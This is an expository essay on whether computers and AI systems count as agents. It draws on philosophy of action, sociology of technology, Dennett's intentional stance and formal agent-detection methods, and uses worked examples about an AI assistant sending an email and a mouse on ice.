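# Are Computers Agents? Hardware, Software, Trained Weights and the Line Between Maintained Artefacts and Living Agents

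## The question and the parts of a computing system

An agent does something, whereas in other things something merely happens. A person who opens a window is an agent, but the window and the draught are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which a fire does not. Computers are hard to classify. Software now books trips, writes and tests code, and sends messages with nobody approving each step, and many people describe it as acting. Others see only a material process that people set up, power and maintain, and they say that the people do all the acting.

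Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that AI is an advanced tool and that the human using it is the only agent. She is responding to the historian Yuval Harari, who said in a television interview that AI is an agent and not a tool because it makes decisions and invents ideas by itself. Margaryan replies that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. Roughly, it looks ahead, means to do what it does, corrects its own conduct along the way and can examine its own aims. She writes that machines currently cannot do these things. She also rejects talk of people "collaborating" with AI, which she thinks mistakes running an algorithm for agency. Her worry is partly political, because talk of machine agency seems to move power from people to machines when, in her view, it goes to whoever designs and controls the machines.

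Chai and Railton (2025), a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, require far less of an agent. Their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI*, updated in July 2026, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals and learning. Their simplest examples are a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a spot on the reef to settle, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, periodically checks the dust and switches itself on or off. They see little reason to deny either one "some title to being an agent", as long as one keeps its narrow limits in mind. A speck of dust blown by a draught might follow the same path as the vacuum cleaner, but nothing in the speck organises the path around a task.

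The two sides could agree on every fact about the vacuum cleaner. Margaryan's four features describe a reflective adult, and by that standard the sponge larva and a newborn baby fail along with the machine. She also asserts more than she shows that machines lack these features, and her word "currently" leaves room for a later machine to have them. Chai and Railton grant the vacuum cleaner so little that a defender of the tool view might accept their claim. So the disagreement is partly about how much to require of an agent and partly about what "AI" refers to. A computer running a modern AI model has several layers, and a claim that is plausible for one layer can be silly for another.

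### One request, from the socket to the inbox

The hardware is the lowest layer and includes the chips, memory, wiring, power supplies and cooling. A program is a list of instructions that the hardware carries out. The trained weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs fit, without anyone writing them one by one, and they are then stored on disk as a file. A running instance is one execution of the model on hardware, with its own inputs and temporary state. An assembled system is a model together with the loop, memory, tools and permissions that let it take many steps toward a task.

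Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to tell Maria that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock. The data centre is already drawing current from the grid, and its power supplies feed the chips at a steady low voltage. The chips' transistors switch on and off billions of times a second. The charges in the circuits change constantly, but their layout stays as the factory made it.

The program that handles requests is running before Ana types anything. It puts the assistant's standing instructions and a description of the available tools in front of her sentence, then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program runs the same code for every user, and only the data it processes differs.

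The next part is the weights, which the program has copied from the disk into the chip's memory. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model with about eight billion weights. They take up roughly 16 of the chip's 24 gigabytes of memory, leaving at most 8 for anything temporary. The system reads the weights to handle Ana's request but does not change them.

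The model now processes all of her tokens in parallel, a phase that engineers call prefill, and produces the first token of its answer. It also leaves something behind: a store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which spares it from working through the prompt again at every later step. For Llama-3.1-8B each token adds two sets of numbers (the "keys" and the "values") in each of 32 layers, for 8 units per layer, with 128 numbers per unit and 2 bytes per number:

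2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

A prompt of 4,096 tokens therefore occupies about half a gigabyte. With a model of 70 billion weights and a prompt of about 130,000 tokens, the cache takes up more than 40 gigabytes, according to figures in the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). This cache is most of what makes Ana's running instance hers, because her request created it and nobody else's request has the same one.

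The system generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which contains 248,320 tokens for the Qwen3.5 models in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026). An ordinary program around the model, rather than the model itself, then picks a token, either by taking the highest score or by drawing at random in proportion to the scores. That program adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Each step rereads the weights and adds to the cache.

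Ana's instance also shares the chip with other instances. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) explains that all the requests in a batch go through the model in one pass, which produces a separate next token for each. When memory runs short, the serving program interrupts some requests and frees their caches, which it must recompute or reload before those requests can continue. An instance is therefore closer to one of several jobs sharing a machine than to a separate machine.

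So far there is only text. For the email to go out, the model must write the name of a tool, an address and a message in an agreed format. A program outside the model recognises the format, checks whether the assistant has permission to use the tool, and passes the message to a mail server. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts a language model alone, which maps prompts to responses and retains nothing between them, with an assembled system, which places the model in a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. Foster also distinguishes the ability to do something from the authority to do it. Being able to send email does not authorise the system to send it for every purpose. Its authority depends on its relation to Ana, so inspecting the machine alone would not reveal it.

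The mail server's confirmation comes back as text, the loop appends it, and the model runs once more. The model produces a closing line for Ana, and the loop stops. In a session with many such rounds, the system can reuse its cache of the earlier tokens and process only the new ones, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) explains.

Very little inside the computer is different afterwards. The serving program can free the cache for other users, and the weights are the same as before Ana typed. Weights usually stay fixed during use, though Chai and Railton point to newer methods, called test-time training, that let a system adapt while in use. The exchange leaves an email in Maria's inbox, an entry in a log and perhaps a note in the assistant's memory file. Anyone who wants to call "the computer" an agent has to say whether they mean the lasting parts, which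 Ana's request did not change, or the mostly temporary state that it did. Even people friendly to the idea tend not to pick the weights. Chai and Railton say that a language model "cannot act on its own", and Foster's definition of an agent excludes a language model that has no memory and no continuing goal.

### What different fields mean by "agent" and "actor"

The word "agent" adds to the confusion because its meaning varies by field. In chemistry, an agent is a substance that brings about a change, such as a bleaching agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a sense nearly as broad, in which agency is "virtually everywhere" because things act on one another whenever they enter into causal relations. It also gives the narrower sense that philosophers usually intend, in which an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and acting typically means doing something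 intentionally. In economics, an agent is whoever makes the choices in a model, whether a person, a company or another organisation.

In law, agency is a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. According to DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, a program can be neither, because the common law requires both parties to be persons, which includes companies. The common law treats a program, like a typewriter or a fax machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it. American statutes on electronic commerce do use the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or answers transactions without human review, but the official commentary to one of them calls such a program a machine and a tool.

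Computer science applies the term "agent" more broadly than any other field, and its definition is the least settled. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) collected the definitions then in use. The best known comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which counts as an agent whatever we can regard as sensing its surroundings and doing something to them in response. A thermostat easily meets this definition. For the computer scientist Pattie Maes, an autonomous agent must also achieve the goals its makers designed it for, by sensing and acting in a complex environment. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required a system that pursues "its own agenda". Much of the argument about computers concerns the wide difference between pursuing the makers' goals and pursuing an agenda of one's own. Foster requires an agent to have a goal, a memory, an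 interface to its environment and a component that works out courses of action while the system runs, so a robot following a preset path is not an agent, however many sensors it carries.

Computer scientists do not treat "agent" and "tool" as opposites either. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic begin by calling agents advanced tools that work more or less independently of the people who delegate to them. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist, count web crawlers and the software in self-driving cars among existing software agents. They still write of AI agents that "they are tools", on the grounds that software cannot consent to a relationship and does not fear a penalty in the way a person does. In both papers, an agent can also be a tool, so the choice in Margaryan's headline is unnecessary.

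"Actor" also has several meanings. In sociology, an actor is a participant in social life whose conduct affects others. Some theories limit the word to people and groups, while others include objects. In programming, an actor is an isolated unit of software that responds to messages and need not have a goal. Foster traces this usage to work by Carl Hewitt and colleagues.

### Agents, moral agents and conscious beings

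Arguments about AI often conflate three questions: whether a thing is an agent, whether it is a moral agent (one that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does), and whether it is conscious (has experiences). A cat hunts and almost certainly feels things, but nobody holds it morally responsible for what it does. Chai and Railton observe that companies pursue goals that are not simply the goals of their members, and that the law fines companies or breaks them up for misconduct, all without supposing that a company has a unified mind. Chai and Railton also call AI systems agents throughout, though they see little reason at present to think these systems have experiences.

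Margaryan is less careful here. In her case against human-machine collaboration, she quotes critics who say that collaborators must be capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. A robot vacuum cleaner has no moral responsibility, but that does not mean it does nothing. The dispute over whether computers are agents is not about consciousness, though anyone who believes that only feeling beings can act will first want to settle whether computers are conscious.

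Margaryan's human at the helm, who picks up tools to reach her own goals, is probably what many people have in mind when they say that a computer is not a real agent. Such a figure can be called a living coordinator, meaning a living being that arranges materials, energy and the work of others for its own ends. One example is a person who decides to build a data centre, buys its chips and hires its technicians. "Living coordinator" is a descriptive label that none of the fields above uses as a technical term. It combines being alive, coordinating and having ends of one's own, which do not always occur together.

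Seven cases recur in the argument because together they show that these properties can occur separately: a thermostat, a bacterium, a robot vacuum cleaner, a patient on a ventilator, a company, a file of trained weights on a disk, and an AI system with a budget to spend.

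## Causing something and doing something

An event is anything that happens, such as a window breaking. An action is something an agent does, such as smashing a window to get into a house. Many philosophers treat actions as a special kind of event but disagree about what makes them special. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* presents the problem as Ludwig Wittgenstein did, by asking what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. Whether a computer can act depends on whether it can have whatever is left over.

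### A branch, a sleepwalker and a burglar

Suppose a gale brings down a branch, which goes through a kitchen window. A sleepwalker puts her elbow through a window in her hall. A burglar takes a hammer to a back window to reach the latch. In English we use the same verb for all three, and say that the branch, the sleepwalker and the burglar each broke a window.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe identified intentional actions by a special sense of the question "Why?", in which the answer gives the person's reason. The burglar can answer that he broke the window to reach the latch. The sleepwalker can only say that she didn't know she was doing it. The branch broke the window because of the gale, which was a cause but not the branch's reason. Anscombe also thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. The burglar doesn't need to hear the glass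 to know that he is breaking a window, whereas the sleepwalker may find out in the morning.

Donald Davidson argued that a reason, which he took to be a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it, explains an action only if it causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he might also want a cream soda that he believes Gus can supply. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he goes for the haircut. For Davidson, this can only mean that the desire for a haircut caused him to go. Some of his opponents answer that it is enough to know that Larry would have gone even if he hadn't wanted the soda, but would have stayed at home if he hadn't needed a haircut.

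The burglar's hammer blow also wakes a baby next door. Davidson holds that the burglar performed one action, a movement of his arm, which can be described as "breaking the window" or "waking the baby". He broke the window intentionally but woke the baby unintentionally. Waking the baby still counts as something he did, because the same movement is intentional under another description. The branch may wake a baby too, but its fall is not intentional under any description, so the branch did not do anything in this sense.

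The sleepwalker is harder to classify. Her elbow going through the glass is not intentional under any description either, so Davidson's account groups it with the branch. But on her way to the hall she may have walked round a chair and opened a door. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry places purposeful activity, such as Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider walking, between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. The detour round the chair seems to belong in this middle category. Much of what computers do might belong there too, and an account of intentional action alone would leave it out.

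Another problem for Davidson's account is that the right desire and belief can cause the right movement without the person acting. He described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by the thought that he lets go. Similarly, the burglar could be standing at the window with the hammer raised when the thought of breaking the glass makes his hand jerk and breaks it. Frankfurt proposed looking at what happens during the movement rather than before it. In a real action the agent guides the movement, so a burglar who was acting would hit harder if the glass held. Engineers routinely build this kind of guidance into machines, but most philosophers who use the idea add it to the requirement of a desire or intention rather than replacing that requirement.

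### Anything that makes a difference

In the 1980s, the sociologists of science Michel Callon and Bruno Latour wanted to describe how scientists win support for their theories. They found that the outcome depended on instruments, microbes and shellfish as well as people. Their approach, actor-network theory, uses the word "actant" for people, other living things and lifeless objects. Latour complained that if action is defined as what humans do intentionally, it is hard to see how a hammer or a door closer could act. He calls anything that makes a difference an actor, so the branch, the sleepwalker, the burglar and the hammer all qualify.

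Latour's speed bump shows why the policy is useful. Drivers slow down for it whether or not they care about the speed limit, because otherwise they would damage their cars. The bump does part of a police officer's job, so a researcher who studied only drivers and police would not understand why the traffic is slow.

Other writers speak of material agency. Andrew Pickering, in *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), described laboratory work as a back-and-forth in which scientists build an apparatus, it fails to behave as they hoped, and they adjust. The archaeologist Lambros Malafouris used the potter's wheel to argue that the potter's movements and the clay shape each other. Both were trying to explain how people and materials produce a result that nobody had fully planned.

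In *Material Agency*, Kirchhoff distinguishes a strong version of the idea from a weak one. On the strong version, which he finds in Latour, if a thing and a person play the same role in an activity, their contributions do not differ in principle. On the weak version, which Kirchhoff defends, the person and the thing form one causal system, but the person's living body contributes something that nothing else can. A blind man's cane extends his sense of touch into the street only because he has a hand to grip it and a posture to hold it from, so it stops doing this when he puts it away. Applied to a computer, the weak version would give the machine a share in what Ana and her assistant do together, but no agency of its own when nobody is involved.

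Peter Taylor makes the main objection to actor-network theory in *Agency and structuredness*, an extract from his book *Unruly Complexity* (2005) published on Intersecting Processes. He writes that Callon and Latour reduce agency to its lowest common denominator, resistance to the agency of others, which leaves out people's purposes and imagination and shows them only as struggling against obstacles. In 1994 the sociologist Monica Casper had already raised a political worry, that granting agency to things can draw attention away from the people who have power over them and should answer for them.

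A defender can reply that tracing effects does not require purpose. We can check whether the speed bump slows traffic without assuming that it has a purpose of its own. The method also does not have to hide the people involved. Puzio (2025), in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, applies it to language models and finds that it reveals the workers and companies that a conversation with a chatbot conceals. The reply defends the method well, but it leaves aside most of what people disagree about when they ask whether computers are agents. If making a difference is enough to be an actor, Ana's assistant and her desk are both actors. Margaryan could accept that and still hold that AI is only a tool.

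### Degrees of activity

The sociologist Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, shares Latour's interest in objects but thinks his concept too flat. His own scale for technical objects has five levels:

| Level | What the object does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer, punch card |
| Semi-active | Performs one part of the work by itself | Record player, machine tool |
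| Reactive | Adjusts through feedback | Adaptive heating |
| Proactive | Starts its own programs | Car stabilisation |
| Cooperative | Coordinates with other units | Mobile robots, smart home |

A brake can occupy any of these levels. A simple mechanical brake is passive. Adding a small motor makes it semi-active, and connecting it to a measuring instrument makes it reactive. The brakes of a high-speed train monitor conditions and start by themselves, and if the brakes on different wheels also exchange signals, they form a cooperative system. Rammert says talk of agency adds nothing at the lowest two or even three levels, where mechanical terms are enough. It becomes useful when parts of a system search for information, choose among several courses and change their behaviour in response to one another. Ana's assistant would be near the top of this scale.

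Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish three levels of activity, whoever or whatever performs it. At the level of causality, a cash machine and a bank clerk do the same thing, because both hand over money. At the level of contingency, the performer could have done something else and selects among options. At the level of intentionality, beliefs, desires and intentions guide the activity, or at least those words are used to control or interpret it. People often operate below this top level. Rammert estimates that only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions, though the figure depends heavily on how one counts activities.

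Rammert's scale is meant to let a researcher describe a mixed system without deciding in advance who the actor is. His example is a flight taking tourists to Tenerife. The pilot is in command, but air traffic controllers direct the route, the airline planned the journey, and the autopilot does most of the flying. Rammert concludes that they share the action. This is a convincing description of a flight, but the scale is less useful for answering a sceptic, because at the level of intentionality Rammert says that a chess program cannot literally intend to win. He studies when people describe programs as having intentions, and leaves open whether such descriptions are ever literally true.

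Promise theory counts even more things as agents. It dates from 2004 and grew out of work on CFEngine, a program for managing the machines in data centres. Burgess (2026) explains in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that central command had proved unworkable on that scale, since each machine must cope with its own circumstances and may never receive an order. So the theory starts from the rule that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. An agent is any bounded active process, and Burgess's examples include atoms, cells, people, software, door handles and emergency exit signs. An agent needs only some internal change of state that no outside influence fully determines, so Burgess can call a door handle an agent without crediting it with free will.

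Cooperation then takes two promises. The sender promises to offer something, which Burgess writes as +b₁, and the receiver promises to accept something, −b₂. Only the overlap, b₁ ∩ b₂, passes between them. If Ana's assistant offers text and attachments to a mail server that accepts only text, only the text gets through. Burgess concludes that the receiver makes the final decision, so whoever relies on a service is responsible for having relied on it. In his view, it doesn't help to blame a chatbot for a bad answer.

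This is sound advice for an engineer, because it means keeping a second supplier, but as a theory of fault it would let the maker of a defective brake blame the driver for trusting it. Burgess treats moral responsibility separately and leaves it to human judgement, norms and law. Calling a program an "agent" in promise theory therefore tells us very little about whether it does things in the burglar's sense, and people who think it doesn't can use the theory equally well.

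### Agency as something people ascribe

The accounts so far place agency in the thing itself or in its effects, but some social scientists look instead at how people treat the thing. According to a conference summary that Cole (1997) passed on to a mailing list in *Re: Tucson reports*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman held that artefacts have agency only as parts of activities that include human agents. She thought it morally and politically unwise to define agency so that people and machines have the same kind. In later work on autonomous weapons, she and Jutta Weber described agency as an effect of how people talk about and work with machines, and rejected the idea that autonomy is built into an entity.

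Timaite and Castelle developed this into a criticism of AI research in *Agents without Agency*. They take from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman the idea that agency has two sides. One is flexibility, which covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. The other is accountability, which means that others praise or blame the agent, ask it for reasons and recognise that it has certain rights and duties. The burglar has both. His neighbours blame him, the police want an explanation, and he had no right to be there. Nobody asks the branch for an explanation, and people may ask the sleepwalker for one but then excuse her.

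Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control over behaviour, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability. They conclude that people now often discuss AI "agents" although the systems have little agency in the social sense. They also suspect a motive, since a company that persuades people its product is an agent may also persuade them to blame the product. To test whether people really regard a system as an agent, they suggest asking whether anyone would praise or blame it, hold it answerable, or give it a present and expect one in return.

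This explains why the same software can be an agent in one setting and a mere program in another, which the other accounts leave out. But ascription cannot fully explain agency. Timaite and Castelle say that blaming a present-day model seems pointless because it has no means of continual learning, and that lack doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the model. They also compare researchers who look for deception in language models to Azande witch-doctors, who find the hidden intentions they assumed from the start. The comparison works only if people can ascribe agency wrongly, and then there must be something for them to be wrong about.

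### Who repairs the output

In *The Shape of Actions* (1999), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch explain why people make such mistakes about computers. They argue that machines cannot act but can mimic one kind of action, which they call mimeomorphic. A person can repeat a mimeomorphic action, such as a salute or a golf swing, by making the same movements again. A polimorphic action has to change with the social setting. Greeting a colleague is polimorphic, because the same greeting a minute later might seem like a joke or an insult. Times Higher Education's *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (2000) gives the book's example of cycling. Keeping a bicycle upright is mimeomorphic, and physicists can write equations for it, while riding in traffic requires understanding what other road users expect.

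On Collins's view, people fill the remaining gap. DevelopSense, a software tester's blog, describes his notion of "repair", in which people fix their interactions with each other and particularly with machines. Someone whose calculator shows 6.9999999 writes down 7. If the assistant's message to Maria reads only "Thursday, 3", she takes it to mean three in the afternoon, because nobody holds meetings at three in the morning. Users supply the missing meaning so easily that they don't notice, and they credit the machine with the result.

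Collins has had to revise the argument because of language models. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he concedes that they enter human language in a way closer to how people do. He now stresses that they have had no upbringing, and that people correct them afterwards to bring them into line with accepted ethics. In effect, this moves much of the repair from the user to the developer. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that people also improve the models by writing things down. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a trick version of the Monty Hall puzzle, a problem about a game show with three doors, and about a year later language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented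 a new version, on which a panel of models and a panel of people gave starkly different answers, and predicted that the models would soon catch up on that one too.

This argument risks being unfalsifiable, because every failure can be taken to show that the intelligence belongs to people, and every later success to show that people wrote down the answer. Success on problems that nobody has discussed would count against it. Collins and Thorne's new puzzle was such a test, and the models did badly. They also say that developments they cannot foresee could undermine their case.

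The idea of repair is harder to apply to a system that works unattended for hours. An assistant asked to write a program might write some code, run it, get an error message, change the code and run it again, perhaps hundreds of times. If a bracket is missing, the compiler, the software that turns code into machine instructions, reports an error and does not fill in what was meant. Nobody reads the intermediate versions or makes sense of them for the system. If the finished program works, the reason cannot be that a user read its mistakes charitably.

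Dependence on a society does not separate a human programmer from the model. People wrote the text that the model learned from, set its task and will decide whether the program is useful, but a human programmer also learned from other people, takes tasks from an employer and has her work reviewed. Collins himself insists that human knowledge belongs to groups. His argument is stronger where no compiler checks the output. If Maria has already had to rearrange her week twice, a cheerful note about a third change will annoy her, and a person may have to notice that before the note is sent. At most, this shows that the assistant is tactless, and people can act without being tactful.

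### "Only a material process"

Many people who reject all talk of computer agency have a shorter argument in mind:

- Computation is only a material process.
- Material processes do not act.
- So computers do not act.

The same argument applies to brains. When the burglar decides to break the window, his nerve cells exchange electrical and chemical signals, which are as material as the processes in a chip. If material processes do not act, he did not act any more than the branch did. Someone could avoid this conclusion by holding that an immaterial soul moves his arm, or could accept that nobody has ever done anything. Anyone who rejects both views has to say that some material processes amount to action and others do not, and the argument then needs a further premise to show that those in computers do not.

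A defender might fairly object that people act and their brains do not, but the same correction applies to machines. A chip does not send an email, and people who call Ana's assistant an agent usually mean the assembled system. Showing that the parts do not act does not settle whether the whole system does.

Perhaps "only" means that causes fully explain what a computer does, with no mention of goals or reasons. But a physiologist could in principle explain the movement of the burglar's arm in the same way, from nerve to muscle to hammer, and the burglar would still have been trying to reach the latch. On Davidson's account, the two descriptions are compatible because they describe the same event. To show that a computer never acts, one would have to show that no description in terms of goals or reasons is true of it, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

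Some philosophers hold that material processes can act, even in very simple things. Brancazio (2023), in *Interactive agential dynamics*, defines an agent as an individual that is the causal source of an asymmetry between itself and its environment. She applies this to self-propelled objects, including lifeless ones such as oil droplets that chemical reactions drive through a liquid. In a standard model of flocking, each particle only turns to match the average direction of its neighbours, yet this produces the patterns seen in starlings and fish. Droplets confined between walls can form travelling bands that pass through each other and form again. Brancazio wants to explain group behaviour without assuming more thought than it needs, and her definition does that well. But it also counts an oil droplet as an agent, and few people who worry about AI agents have such a minimal kind of agency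 in mind.

The candidates for the missing premise exclude different things. John Searle held that a machine could think only if it had "the same causal powers as brains". Brains are made of matter, so he was not objecting to matter itself, but until someone says which powers these are, the premise does little more than repeat the conclusion. Requiring consciousness would exclude companies, and would leave it uncertain whether computers are agents for as long as it is uncertain whether they are conscious. Requiring accountability would exclude cats, and requiring upbringing in a society would exclude newborn babies. Anyone who holds that nothing people designed and set going can act has to explain why a sheepdog, which people bred and trained for a purpose, does anything when it herds sheep. Two further candidates have detailed theories behind them. One is that an agent must produce and preserve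 itself, as a living cell does. The other is that an agent must have goals and represent its surroundings, which may not require life.

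## Testing for agency by prediction and intervention

Nobody can observe a goal directly in a machine or a cat, so philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests based on behaviour. Some check how well we can predict what a thing does by assuming it has goals. Others change the thing's circumstances and check whether its behaviour adapts. The tests don't depend on what the thing is made of, so the same test can apply to a cat, a thermostat and Ana's assistant.

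### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Suppose a thermostat in a hall is set to 20 degrees and switches the boiler on when the hall cools to 18. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies, called stances, for predicting what such a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thermostat's materials to predict that a metal strip will bend as it cools until it closes a contact. From the design stance, we ignore the metal and assume that the thermostat will work as its designers intended. This saves effort but fails when something breaks. In Dennett's example, anyone can predict from an alarm clock's settings when it will ring, but not after somebody has pumped it full of liquid helium.

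From the intentional stance, we treat the thermostat as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. If we take it to want the hall at 20 degrees and to believe that the hall is colder, we predict that it will turn on the boiler.

People constantly predict one another's behaviour from beliefs and desires. Dennett notes that this strategy also works on most mammals, on chess computers and even on clams, which stay shut while they "believe" that danger is near. If it yields many reliable predictions of a thing's behaviour, he calls that thing an intentional system, and he holds that being one is all it takes to have beliefs and desires. On this view, a machine whose behaviour we can predict well enough from its goals already has the beliefs and desires that an agent needs.

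Attributing beliefs and desires to something has to help us predict what we couldn't already predict, though. Dennett gives the example of a lectern. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. He excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and made up the beliefs to match. With a chess computer, working out what would help it win is often the only practical way to predict its next move.

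What is practical, however, depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict the thermostat from its wiring without talking about what it wants, so it might seem to be an agent for the householder but not for the engineer. Robert Nozick extended this objection to people. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict us from our particles. From their point of view, it seems, we would have no beliefs or desires.

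Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but countless other movements, by him or by another broker, would have had the same effect on the market. A Martian who thinks only about particles will not notice that all these movements are ways of ordering the shares. Dennett says we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

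This answer works well for people but less well for the thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition that helps to explain why. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. They belong together only because the animal is after food. In a simple thermostat, the bending strip explains every case, so adding a goal tells us nothing more.

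Dennett calls the thermostat a degenerate case. It does not even have beliefs about heat, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we add a camera that detects people shivering, some knowledge of geography and the job of choosing and buying the fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until it becomes natural to say that its beliefs are about the warmth of this room. Ana's assistant has gone far in this direction. Engineers can inspect every weight in its model but have no practical way to work out from the weights what it will write to Maria. A forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that the intentional stance is the best tool we have for explaining what language models do.

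### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. We describe a system as a device by giving a rule that turns its inputs into outputs, and as an agent by giving a goal that its outputs serve. Each description assigns a probability to what the system does, so an observer can compare them with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a belief.

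Consider a dot that moves left or right along a line, with a goal at the right-hand end. In ten moves it goes right nine times. An agent model that gives each move toward the goal a probability of 0.9 assigns this exact sequence a probability of

0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387.

For a device that flips a coin, the probability is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098.

The agent model does about 40 times better. An observer who started with no preference between the two explanations should now be about 97.5 per cent confident in the agent explanation.

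But a device that goes right nine times out of ten, wherever the goal is, would also produce the sequence with a probability of 0.0387. More moves with the goal in the same place would not distinguish this device from the agent, but moving the goal would. If we move the goal to the left-hand end and the dot goes left in nine of the next ten moves, those moves favour the agent over the device by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to 1. If the dot instead goes right in nine of the ten, they favour the device by the same odds.

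Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their agent models headed for one of the balloons, with some chance of error. Their device models reacted only to the last move and the kind of square straight ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The experimenters made the triangle follow various paths and calculated how well each family of models explained them. Their likelihoods give these odds:

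| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The odds measure the strength of the evidence for agency, not the amount of agency, so the detour can score higher than the direct route. The method also compares only two explanations, agent and device. Neither fits random movement well, but the method classifies it as a device because that explanation fits slightly better.

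On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward a different one. The agent model is favored over the device model by about 700 trillion to 1 if it allows for changes of mind, but the device model is favored by about a trillion to 1 if it doesn't. Whether the triangle looks like an agent on this path therefore depends on whether the observer assumes that agents can change their minds.

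Orseau and colleagues accept this relativity and describe the result as a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. Unlimited computing power would also affect the result. An observer who had it could use a rule that works out the best moves for any given goal, so describing an agent as a device would never take much longer than describing it by its goal. Nozick's Martians are in a similar position. As one remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the computing time a description needs as well as its length.

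They put the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the position on the board. Describing its reactions would take a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" takes four words. On this account, a system can be entirely reactive and still be easier to understand as an agent.

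### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such a comparison considers only what the system actually does. A rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so perfectly serve the goal of stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to make the most profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy (the rule that determines what they do given what they observe) if their actions affected the world differently.

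Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it intended only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse steps right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it steps left, the chance is 0.3. Now make the ice so treacherous that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The chances are reversed, and a mouse that wants the cheese should step left in order to slide right. A mouse with a mere habit of stepping right would keep stepping right.

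To make the test exact, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variables. Ordinary variables record what happens on one occasion, such as which way the mouse steps, where it ends up and whether it finds the cheese. Mechanism variables record the rules behind those events, namely how the ice behaves, where the cheese tends to be and how the mouse chooses. An experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its way of choosing has changed too.

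The same method can separate goals from means. Suppose the experimenter arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

The thermostat fails the test. Suppose someone replaces the boiler with a cooling unit on the same switch. When the hall gets cold, the thermostat turns on the unit, the hall gets colder, and the thermostat leaves the unit running. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

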